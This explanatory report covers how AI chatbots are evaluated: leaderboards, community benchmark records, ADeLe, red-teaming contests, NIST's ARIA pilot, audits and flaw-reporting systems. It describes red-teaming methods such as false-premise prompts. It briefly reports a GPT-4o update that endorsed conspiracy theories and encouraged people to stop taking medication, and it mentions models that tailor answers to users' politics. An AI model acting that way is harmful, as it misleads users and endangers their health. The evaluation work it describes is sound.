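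Even if all this holds, the score measures only how often people prefer a model's answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that voters choose the answer they find more helpful. Someone who doesn't know the answer to their own question may not notice that the more appealing reply is wrong.

In this invented example, model A is right 80% of the time and model B 90%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one answer is right, voters notice the error 30% of the time and choose the right answer. Otherwise they go by style and choose A 65% of the time. A wins about 62% of the votes and ranks 87 points above B, despite making twice as many errors. If voters noticed every such error, A would still win 56%, because both answers are right in most comparisons and style decides those votes.

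Preferences also depend on who is asking. The experiment with personalised prompts suggested that describing the user's needs in the prompt can change which model wins. A ranking based on everyone's votes may not match a particular user's preferences, and it doesn't show how often a model answers correctly on any task.

### Choosing the best score

Singh and colleagues investigated LMArena using data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, covering January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

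Every score contains some luck, so the best of several scores tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a developer who can choose will publish the higher score. With errors of that size, choosing the higher score from two identical copies adds about 6 points on average, and choosing the highest from 27 adds about 22.

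Real versions of a model differ, so part of the gain from choosing the best one is an actual improvement, at least at pleasing LMArena's voters. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations, but they report the results inconsistently. In one place they give a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 from testing 20. Under the same conditions, testing more versions can't lower the expected maximum score, so neither figure is reliable.

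Developers can use the prompts for training, but they had unequal access to the data. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in one model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, though the benefits on other tasks were limited. New questions therefore don't fully protect a ranking, because a developer can train a model on the kinds of questions and answers its voters like.

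LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, without notice to their developers. If older models are rarely compared with newer ones, it becomes harder to place both reliably on one scale.

Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models in the ranking, and they disclose this. LMArena disputed the paper when it appeared, inviting all developers to submit more models and arguing that the process isn't unfair to a developer just because another submits more tests. This reply addresses access, though Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew they could test privately. Even with equal access, choosing the highest of several noisy scores would still inflate the result.

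These figures cover LMArena up to April 2025, so they can't show how it treats models in late 2026. Before relying on a small lead in a current ranking, a reader should find out whether the developer privately tested other versions of the model and whether those versions' scores are public.

### Shared records of scores

Results for the same model and benchmark can also differ because testers use different settings. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* cites reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for an old model, LLaMA 65B, on the general-knowledge test MMLU. Two projects that launched in February 2026 try to make such differences visible.

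*Community Evals* (2026) announced a project for collecting benchmark scores on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The creators of a benchmark add a file that specifies how to run it. Anyone can then submit a score for any model, with a link to a paper or a log as the source. The score appears on the model's page and in the benchmark's ranking, labelled as a community result if it didn't come from the model's developer. The project started with four benchmarks.

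A score can have a community label without anyone having checked it. Hugging Face describes a separate "verified" badge as proof that a result can be reproduced, but the announcement doesn't explain how a result gets one. Developers can reject submissions and hide results on their own models' pages. The site keeps a history of changes, but a reader who looks only at the ranking could miss a hidden unfavourable result.

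The EvalEval Coalition, a group spanning several institutions, asks contributors to its Every Eval Ever project for a fuller record, including who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used and what the score means. Contributors can also attach the model's answer to each question. A coalition tool sends scores from these records to Hugging Face, with a link back to the full record, and flags cases where Hugging Face already has a different score for the same model and test.

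An organisation that submits data through its own Hugging Face account gets a verified checkmark on the coalition's site. The checkmark confirms who supplied the result, but it does not mean that anyone else has repeated the test.

The collection holds about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks. These results cover at most about 0.5% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Most are averages, so to see which tasks a model fails, a reader needs the answers to individual questions, which contributors may leave out.

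A small group could publish its own tasks as a benchmark and ask Hugging Face to list it. Others could then repeat the test on new models. But the group would first need to remove private details from tasks based on tenants' letters, and developers could train on the published tasks.

### Can benchmark data make a map?

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", uses benchmark results to predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task. Its developers released a preprint in 2025 and published the method in Nature in April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*).

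The method starts by rating how much a task demands on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how much work it involves. Each scale currently runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+". GPT-4o, a language model, followed written instructions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

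Next, the researchers gave the questions to 15 models and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, an ability of 4 for logical reasoning means the model should solve about half the questions at level 4, so its answers at that level still need checking.

One of the 15 models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had an ability of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand 2 and 1 on these scales, and the model got 90.5% right. Typical questions in OlymMATH Hard demand around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model got 13.3% right. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but an average score on one would be a poor guide to the other.

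The ratings also show what benchmarks actually test. MedCalcBench is supposed to measure medical calculation, but it turned out to depend mainly on finding the relevant details in the text. In a summary of 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team scores each one's validity by how closely the abilities it claims to measure match those it does measure. The best scored 40%, and nine scored zero. Someone who wants a model for medical calculations could therefore learn more from the questions the model missed than from the benchmark's name and the model's average score.

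To make predictions, the researchers trained a program on the ratings and each model's past results. The program also accounted for how easily someone could guess the answer. They measured its accuracy with AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect predictions score 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The last column of the table is a calculation for a model that is wrong 16% of the time, assuming that the program's scores for right and wrong answers follow two equally wide bell curves.

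| What the program predicts | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates | Answers a user must check to find 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point | 52% |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points | 58% |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points | 67% |
| Any question, using only the model's average score | 0.50 | – | 90% |

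The predictions would save a fair amount of checking, but a user whose work is unlike the familiar benchmarks would still have to check two-thirds of the answers. An average gap of 4 points also matters when the choice depends on whether the failure rate is above or below 8.3%.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, claims that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. The number appears to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't the share of predictions that were right. The AUROC for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85.

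The 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* suggests two reasons why predictions get worse on new benchmarks. The 63 tasks in the collection don't cover every combination of demands, and few questions are hard enough to challenge the strongest models. More varied and harder questions might help.

ADeLe also generally predicts more failures on more demanding tasks, but jaggedness includes failures on tasks that demand very little, such as Bhatia's puzzle that was one move from finished. ADeLe's scale for unusual tasks may catch some of these. But if a model misreads electricity bills with a credit from an earlier month, a rating of general abilities could easily miss the difference between those bills and the rest, which a bookkeeper would find by testing both kinds.

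ADeLe's developers produced all the accuracy figures, using models available when the preprint appeared in March 2025. Much stronger models have since been released. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the rating scales to study propensities (what models tend to do), not whether ADeLe predicts correct answers. A useful next test would be for outsiders to publish ADeLe's predictions for a current model on tasks from people's work, then compare them with the results.

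### Which results to rely on

Benchmarks are most useful for choosing which models to try. They deserve some trust if the tasks resemble the user's work, someone has audited the marking, and the gap between models is large compared with the known faults. A three-point lead on SWE-bench Pro is no reason to switch models, because it amounts to 22 tasks and at least 200 of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

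A vote-based ranking is a reasonable guide to which model people enjoy using. That may be enough for someone who wants a birthday poem, but someone asking about tax rates needs to know whether the answers are correct, which votes don't establish.

Community results are more useful for deciding which answers to check when they cover the user's task, model version and settings, and include the number of attempts. A few well-documented failures are a reason to check similar answers even if the model has a high benchmark score, but a lack of reported failures isn't a reason to stop checking.

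Neither source is enough for a task that depends on unusual or private material, or where a mistake would be expensive. The bookkeeper can use a benchmark to choose two chatbots that read documents well, and other users' reports to learn which kinds of bill cause trouble. But the bookkeeper still needs to test the chosen chatbot on the co-operative's own bills before paying bills without checking each one.

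## How does community testing compare with red-teaming and formal audit?

A bookkeeper who tests a chatbot on the co-operative's bills wants to know how often it will get them wrong, while a red team tries to find out whether it can make the chatbot do anything harmful at all. The name comes from the American military, which used a "red team" in the 1960s to model the Soviet Union's behaviour (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Computer security specialists took up the practice, and AI companies now use it to look for faults in their models.

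A red team has done its job if it finds one serious failure, however many attempts that took, so the finding alone doesn't show how often the model fails. Suppose each prompt a red team tries has an independent 1% chance of causing a failure. After 300 prompts, the team has about a 95% chance of having seen at least one failure (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). If each prompt had a 10% chance instead, 30 prompts would give about the same chance. The team would report the same finding in both cases. Red teams also choose prompts that look likely to cause trouble, so even a full count of their attempts wouldn't give the failure rate for ordinary tasks such as copying a bill.

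A group that tests a chatbot through ordinary use can miss a rare fault. Suppose the chatbot reveals one user's private details to another in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations. A group that collects 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing this, and would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. Yet at a million conversations a day, the fault would occur about ten times daily. A red team that suspects such a fault can look for it directly. That effort makes sense for a fault that does serious harm even once, but rarely for a minor one such as a misread date.

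### Two contests at DEF CON

In August 2023, DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, hosted what was then the largest public red-teaming event for AI. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested language models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics over two and a half days.

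Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reports success rates of 76% for submissions meant to elicit faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. The rate was only 20% for attempts to get a chatbot to excuse human rights violations.

As in "Beat the Machine", these figures are shares of what people chose to submit, not failure rates in ordinary use. If each submission came from a separate conversation, contestants submitted fewer than one conversation in six. If that proportion also held for mathematics, successful submissions would make up about 12% of all mathematics conversations.

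Contestants did better with questions that contained a mistaken assumption than with elaborate tricks. When one of them asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affects the world economy, the chatbot accepted the premise, although Qatar is not a significant producer. Ordinary users make mistaken assumptions too, without meaning to test anything. The chatbots are now old, but people mapping the reliability of a current model can easily add a few such questions to their tests.

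The second contest, in August 2024, required contestants to report more than isolated failures. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes it as a trial of a system for reporting AI flaws, modeled partly on how security researchers report software weaknesses. Contestants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They had to find problems missing from its model card, which summarizes what the model is meant to do and how well it does it.

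*How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains the rules of the contest in which its author won the prize for best single submission. Contestants had to show that the model performed worse than claimed in its model card. If the claim was, for example, that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups, a single bad answer wouldn't disprove it. From the second day, the highest prizes required hundreds of samples.

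A 10% failure rate in 20 questions is weak evidence against the card, but the same rate in 100 questions is much stronger. If the model really refuses 95% of such questions, it will still fail at least 2 times in 20 about a quarter of the time, but at least 10 times in 100 only about 3% of the time.

Contestants could also mislead themselves by searching many groups for one that the model treats badly. Someone who tests 20 groups separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. As with the tenants' letters, contestants can check a suspicious result by drawing a new sample.

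The winning report was about legal advice, which OLMo's model card didn't mention. OLMo gave incorrect advice and described laws that don't exist. The judges asked for 20 different prompts, and the report gave statistics on how often they worked. The Allen Institute then added a warning to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice and isn't meant to replace qualified professionals. The report is close to an entry in a reliability map, except that the winner wrote the prompts to mislead the model.

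### The same applications, tested three ways

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared red-teaming with ordinary use more directly in its ARIA pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three kinds of testing. Testers gave each application a fixed list of prompts in model testing, tried to make it break its rules in red-teaming, and used it much as they would in real life in field testing.

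The pilot report, NIST (2025), includes the instructions for each method. For a travel planner, red-teamers had to get the application to confidently state false travel information, while field testers had to plan a trip that suited them. Annotators then read the conversations and judged whether the application had broken its rules by giving prohibited information or withholding required information.

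The table shows rule-breaking scores from three of the pilot's tests, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher is worse. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the applications had different tasks.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide that must avoid spoilers | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

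Red-teaming gave a worse score than ordinary use for all three applications, but the gap was small for the travel planner and large for the other two. A user therefore can't estimate everyday reliability by applying a standard correction to a red-teaming result. The meal planner scored worst on the fixed prompts, a set of only eight that included requests involving a nut allergy, coeliac disease and food that was as raw as possible. A designer's prompts can be harder than what most people ask, even when nobody is trying to make the application fail.

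These are example scores from a pilot, so they can't establish how the three methods usually compare. In 111 of their 741 judgements (15%), annotators couldn't tell whether an application had broken its rules. On a broader measure of validity, the scores depended on who gave them. Users rated the television guide worse than the annotators did, and the other two applications better.

NIST expects large field tests to reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" using a system does good or harm. A reliability map is meant to show nearly the same things about a model's mistakes. NIST can give every tester the same instructions and record every conversation, which most volunteer groups can't do. But volunteers bring tasks they need to finish, where a wrong answer has consequences.

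### What red-teaming reports leave out

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including the 2023 contest and OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, and surveyed 104 research papers. All six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, which is a strong argument for red-teaming. But the researchers found little agreement on what red-teaming should cover or how to do it.

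Red teams can miss risks partly because of how they spend their time. Crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to a subject where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Experts had more time, in two cases six or seven months before release, but whoever selected them influenced which risks they examined.

Organisations published specific examples from only three of the six red-teaming exercises, and none disclosed the full cost. Companies described some of the measures they took in response, but often in too little detail for an outsider to tell whether they had worked. None of the exercises led a company to withhold a model, though fixes may have been enough. A statement such as "we red-teamed this model" therefore gives a user very little information. Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming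 as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". They based this on public reports up to early 2024, and companies may have done more than they disclosed.

Red-teaming results can depend on the instructions testers receive. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which the instructions varied. In simulations with the same tester, changing only the instructions altered the success rate. Instructions with examples were associated with more successes, and instructions that explicitly defined the harm were associated with fewer. Two teams could therefore report different rates for the same model because their instructions differed.

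AI systems did the testing in these simulations, so people might respond to the instructions less strongly, or differently. It is still sensible for red teams to publish their instructions, just as people mapping a model's reliability should publish the exact prompt and the rule for judging answers.

*Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can uncover failures that expert teams don't anticipate, for example in another language or culture. But these findings can help other users decide what to check only if someone publishes them. In October 2024, a US government exercise tested office software that used generative AI. The organisers recruited from the 30 highest-scoring participants in the ARIA pilot, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the exercise found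 139 new ways to break AI systems, and that the government reportedly held back the results for political reasons.

### What makes an examination an audit

Wood and Duggan, cited by Feffer and colleagues, warn that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may share less about the weaknesses they know of. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 existing audit schemes, for subjects ranging from organic food to nursing homes, to work out what AI audits would need. They looked at what each audit covers, how independent the auditor is, what the auditor may see, which professional standards apply, and what happens afterwards.

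An audit needs precise criteria. Raji and colleagues suggest asking whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of housing law instead of asking "Is there bias?", which is too vague. Similarly, an audit of whether a chatbot is good at tax needs a list of tax situations, a source for the right answers and a maximum acceptable error rate.

A third-party auditor may not be fully independent, because the company under audit may choose and pay the auditor. Raji and colleagues warn that if the company also controls the scope and access, and little happens afterwards, the audit may work no better than one the company does itself. They cite an audit of the hiring-software company HireVue in which HireVue set the scope and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results.

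Evidence from other industries supports the concern that auditors' ties to those they inspect can make them lenient. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when their pay came from a common fund instead of from the firms they audited. Car owners were less likely to return to emissions testing stations that had failed their vehicles, which gives stations a reason to be lenient. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at sites they had visited before.

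Community testers avoid most of these conflicts. The developer doesn't choose or pay them, and usually can't tell which conversations are tests. This last advantage may be large. Raji and colleagues describe a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner wards during inspection periods. A chatbot company that knows an auditor's schedule could prepare in a similar way, but it can't easily prepare for an unannounced test by a bookkeeper who uploads an electricity bill.

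But community testers lack other things that make an audit work. They don't need accreditation, and they can publish a careless result without professional consequences, while a financial auditor in the United States who breaks the independence rules can be fined or banned from the industry. Audited organisations also have to let auditors see confidential information, whereas some companies have threatened outside investigators with legal action.

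User reports about chatbots might still help auditors decide where to look, since complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes did in later inspections. Auditors would have to allow for people who seldom complain. For example, residents of low-income and minority areas were less likely to report problems with their streets to one American complaints line.

Raji and colleagues also give an example of outsiders correcting an official test. NIST had the expertise and access to test facial recognition software, and did so regularly, but for years it didn't measure whether accuracy differed between demographic groups. After an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem, NIST measured the differences and found that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

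### Is it enough to test from outside?

Nearly all community testers have black-box access, which means they can enter prompts and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors also need white-box access, which lets them examine and modify the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access, which gives them documents, training data and the results of internal tests.

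One major objection to black-box testing is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. A failure shows that a problem exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of good answers can guarantee that there isn't one. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model why it gave an answer doesn't solve this, because its explanation may not match what produced the answer.

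Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that might adjust its answers to please users with particular political views. An auditor without access to the model's internals can only compare its answers to different users and look for a pattern. An auditor with access might find no trace of the user's politics in the model's internal activity, which would be stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers in this way. Methods for examining internals are still imperfect, and nobody has shown how to analyse a whole large model thoroughly.

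Developers worry that giving auditors deeper access to a model would lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests remotely without copying the model, or having them work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. They note that nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle sensitive information.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. This access is useful because it lets auditors gather evidence about the system people actually use, whatever is inside it, but only if they test the same product with the same settings as the public.

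The case for black-box testing is fairly strong when the goal is to advise users. A bookkeeper who tests a chatbot on a random sample of bills can put an upper limit on its error rate for similar bills, and doesn't need a guarantee that it will never misread one. Casper and colleagues say a limited test needs further assumptions, and random sampling supplies one of that kind. If checking is worthwhile only above an 8.3% error rate, 35 different bills read without an error are enough to justify not checking, and seeing the model's inner workings would add little.

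The answer changes when one failure could do great harm. An error rate below 1% may be acceptable when a model copies bills, but not when each error leaks someone's medical records. Black-box testing on an affordable scale can't rule out a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Documents could help more than access to the model's internals. With a record of when the company last updated its tax rates, for instance, testers would know which questions to repeat.

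### Auditing the model or the whole product

A chatbot usually contains more than a model. The company that runs it may add standing instructions, a database, safety filters and a memory of the user, some of them bought from other companies. In their 2026 conference paper, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh argue that auditors have to examine how these parts affect one another.

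They give the example of a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the situation as a mental health crisis. The language model then responds as if to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. An audit of the model alone might find nothing wrong, because the model responded appropriately to its input. An audit of the finished product could detect the unnecessary report but might not reveal which part caused it.

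Neumann and Singh propose tracing information through the system to see how each part changes it. This would be difficult when several companies are involved, because each usually sees only its own part. Systems that choose their tools as they go are harder still to trace, because similar requests may take different routes. The paper uses a hypothetical example and doesn't measure how often such problems occur, so it can't show how much existing audits miss.

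Some red teams test complete products. Microsoft's team has tested more than 100, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Community testers nearly always test complete products, because that is all they can get. They would notice the unnecessary report but would have trouble finding its cause. Their results also apply only to the product they tested, not to other chatbots built on the same model.

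### What the law requires of developers

Laws on advanced AI have so far focused mainly on catastrophic risks. Providers of general-purpose AI systems that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a document describing how they manage those risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a similar document and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own document. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

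That uncertainty comes partly from the documents. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' documents on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Many of the promises used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which give an auditor nothing definite to check. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

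The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that. The criteria are also demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so better documents were possible.

None of this helps much with ordinary mistakes. A company could perfectly follow its plan for preventing catastrophes and still have a chatbot that gives the wrong tax rate. An audit of everyday reliability would need its own criteria, and someone with the authority to make the company act on the result.

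### Four ways to test a tax chatbot

The table sets out how the four kinds of testing differ in their typical form.

| | Community testing | Benchmark | Red-teaming | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How often does ordinary use go wrong, and on which tasks? | How well do models do on a fixed set of tasks? | Can someone make the system fail in a harmful way? | Does the system meet stated criteria? |
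| Who picks the tests | Users, from their own work | The designers | The red team, within its instructions | The auditor, based on the criteria |
| Access | The product as the public gets it | Usually the model alone | Anything from the public product to a version without safeguards | Ideally also documents, internal tests and the model's inner workings |
| What may be concluded | An error rate for similar tasks, if testers sampled fairly and counted every try | A score on those tasks, if the marking is sound | That a failure is possible | That the system met or missed the criteria |
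| Who must respond | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless whoever commissioned the work has agreed to | The audited company, if a law or contract requires it |

In this invented example, 10,000 people in the United Kingdom use a chatbot for help with their tax returns. The chatbot has two faults. The first is that it uses the address in a user's account to decide whether Scottish income tax rates apply, but the correct rates for someone who moves depend on where they lived for most of the tax year. Three per cent of users moved into or out of Scotland during the year, and half of them, 150 people, get the wrong rates. The second fault is that the chatbot shows a user part of someone else's tax return in one of every 100,000 ordinary conversations.

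Volunteers at an advice charity test the chatbot on 200 questions, drawn at random from those its users ask. They have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer caused by a move, and on average they will see three. If they notice that the people asking had all moved, they can test more cases like these and publish a warning. They have only a 0.2% chance of seeing the privacy fault. They can send the company a report, but it has no duty to reply. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients rarely share such reports, so other developers with the same problem may never hear of it.

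A benchmark of 500 standard tax questions could help the company choose a model. But if none of the questions involves a move, the chosen model could score 98% and the chatbot would still mislead the same 150 people. Adding questions about moves might not expose the problem either, because the model may answer correctly when the question includes all the facts. The fault lies in how the chatbot uses the stored address.

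A red team told to look for privacy problems has a good chance of finding the second fault, which could be the more serious of the two. It may never ask about moving house. If it does, it can report that the chatbot sometimes gives the wrong rates, but not that this affects 150 people in 10,000.

An auditor with access to the company's records can trace the wrong rates to the address field and count the users affected. If the audit's terms allow it, the auditor can also require the company to correct the fault and contact those users. Whether an audit finds the fault depends on its criteria. An auditor hired only to check privacy could correctly approve the chatbot on privacy without asking it anything about tax.

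Someone who moved from Leeds to Glasgow in June needs to know which tax rates apply before filing a return, which may be long before any audit is finished. The charity's warning gives them a reason to check the rates with the tax authority, even if the volunteers don't know why the chatbot gets them wrong.

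## How do findings reach developers, and how soon do they expire?

The charity's warning about Scottish tax rates protects the people who read it, but the chatbot will keep giving the wrong rates until the company finds out and corrects it. Public complaints sometimes get a company to correct a model quickly. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version was annoying, had got worse at quantitative work, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had reversed the update by 29 April, about a week later.

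*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that likes and reposts helped by showing how many people had the same problem. The fault also spread easily on social media because it affected nearly everyone and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A mistake that affects only people who moved to Scotland is unlikely to spread as far. At about the same time, Reddit users described severe mental health crises that ChatGPT appeared to have caused, and OpenAI took no comparable public action. That problem was harder to fix than one bad update, but Dai and colleagues suspect it also mattered that people described individual cases rather than a pattern.

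Clicking a thumbs-down button takes less effort than writing a post, and the company can link each click to a conversation. But a click doesn't show what was wrong, and users can't flag an error they haven't noticed. Judging by the students' ratings, some of the MonitrLLM conversations with false claims might well have received a thumbs-up.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report faults, produce more detailed reports but often exclude ordinary wrong answers. Longpre and colleagues found that many of these programmes focus on traditional security flaws and leave out misinformation and bias. Google's programme, for example, sends complaints about content to a separate channel. Companies also tend to resolve bounty reports one at a time, so ten reports about the same kind of bill may lead to ten small repairs without anyone investigating what the bills have in common.

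### One report for several companies

Someone who finds the same fault in three companies' chatbots usually has to report it three times, because recipients rarely share reports with each other. The 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared ask for from 7 to 53 pieces of information, and only three accept anonymous reports. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that some of these systems existed.

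Their system, FLARE-AI, is meant to replace the separate forms with one. It builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, which reviewed the law and existing ways of disclosing flaws and included a worksheet for reporting them. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs the user to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which questions come next.

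A FLARE-AI report requires only six fields but can have up to 30, including steps to reproduce the flaw, a session identifier that helps the company find the session in its logs, and statistics on how often the flaw occurs. The user can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, public agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the products named in the report. It keeps no copy by default.

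For the tax chatbot, the charity could attach its 200 questions, the number of wrong answers and the correct rates, and note that the people affected had all moved. This would help the company much more than a screenshot of one wrong rate.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025. In some sessions, security researchers used early prototypes of the FLARE-AI reporting form to report real flaws they had found. They encountered unclear terms, questions without an "unknown" option, and nowhere to explain an uploaded file, and the team fixed these problems. Because these testers were experienced security researchers, the sessions don't show whether someone without that background, such as a bookkeeper, could complete the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

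### When do separate reports become a pattern?

To learn whether a problem one person reports has also affected others, Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people report experiences with a particular system, an organisation combines the reports as they arrive, and certain results trigger action. Sending a single report to more recipients doesn't reveal whether other people have had the same problem.

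Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which has to reply. That may help the customer, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that has followed from analysing the complaints together. Analysts use the vaccine safety system VAERS to look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Doctors had noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of VAERS reports showed that the added risk was concentrated in younger men.

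A companion paper turns this idea into a statistical test. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of all users, μ₀. They look for groups where

μ > βμ₀,

with β chosen in advance. A group may send many reports because it has more bad experiences or because its members complain more readily. If the group sends at most b times as many reports per bad experience as the average user, its rate of bad experiences is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, for example, the group has problems at least 1.4 times as often as the average user.

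Reports arrive one by one, so anyone who repeats an ordinary significance test after each report has many chances to raise a false alarm. The researchers use sequential tests, which limit the chance of *ever* raising one, however often the test is repeated.

Here is a simple test of that kind for the tax chatbot. Three per cent of users moved into or out of Scotland, so with β = 1.75 the charity tests whether these users send more than 5.25% of the reports. It starts with a score of 1 and sets 20% as the share it hopes to detect. Each report from someone who moved multiplies the score by 0.20/0.0525, or about 3.81. Each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.80/0.9475, or about 0.844. If the true share is 5.25% or less, the score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. If the charity raises an alarm only when a score reaches 200, it can therefore watch ten groups with at most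 a 5% chance of any false alarm.

If seven of the first 28 reports come from people who moved, the score is about 333, which is strong evidence of a pattern. Fewer than 30 reports can be enough when one group stands out this much. Smaller patterns need a different setting, because if people who moved sent 10% of the reports, the score would tend to fall, since 10% is closer to 5.25% than to 20%.

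On real data about vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the test identified groups already known to be disproportionately harmed, using a fraction of the data that had first revealed them. But the charity has to know how many of the chatbot's users moved, and the company is more likely to have that figure. The charity also can't determine b from the reports. People who have just moved may be unusually alert to Scottish rates, and an organised campaign could inflate any group's share. Even a correct alarm only shows that one group has more trouble than average. To find out how often the chatbot gets their rates wrong, the charity still needs a random sample of questions.

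### Who has to act, and who is protected?

A company that collects reports about its own product knows when it changed the product and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. Outsiders can publish what they find but can't fix the product. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but, as Dai and colleagues point out, never confirmed that the study led to any specific change. Outside projects also run out of money, so users can't rely on their registers staying open.

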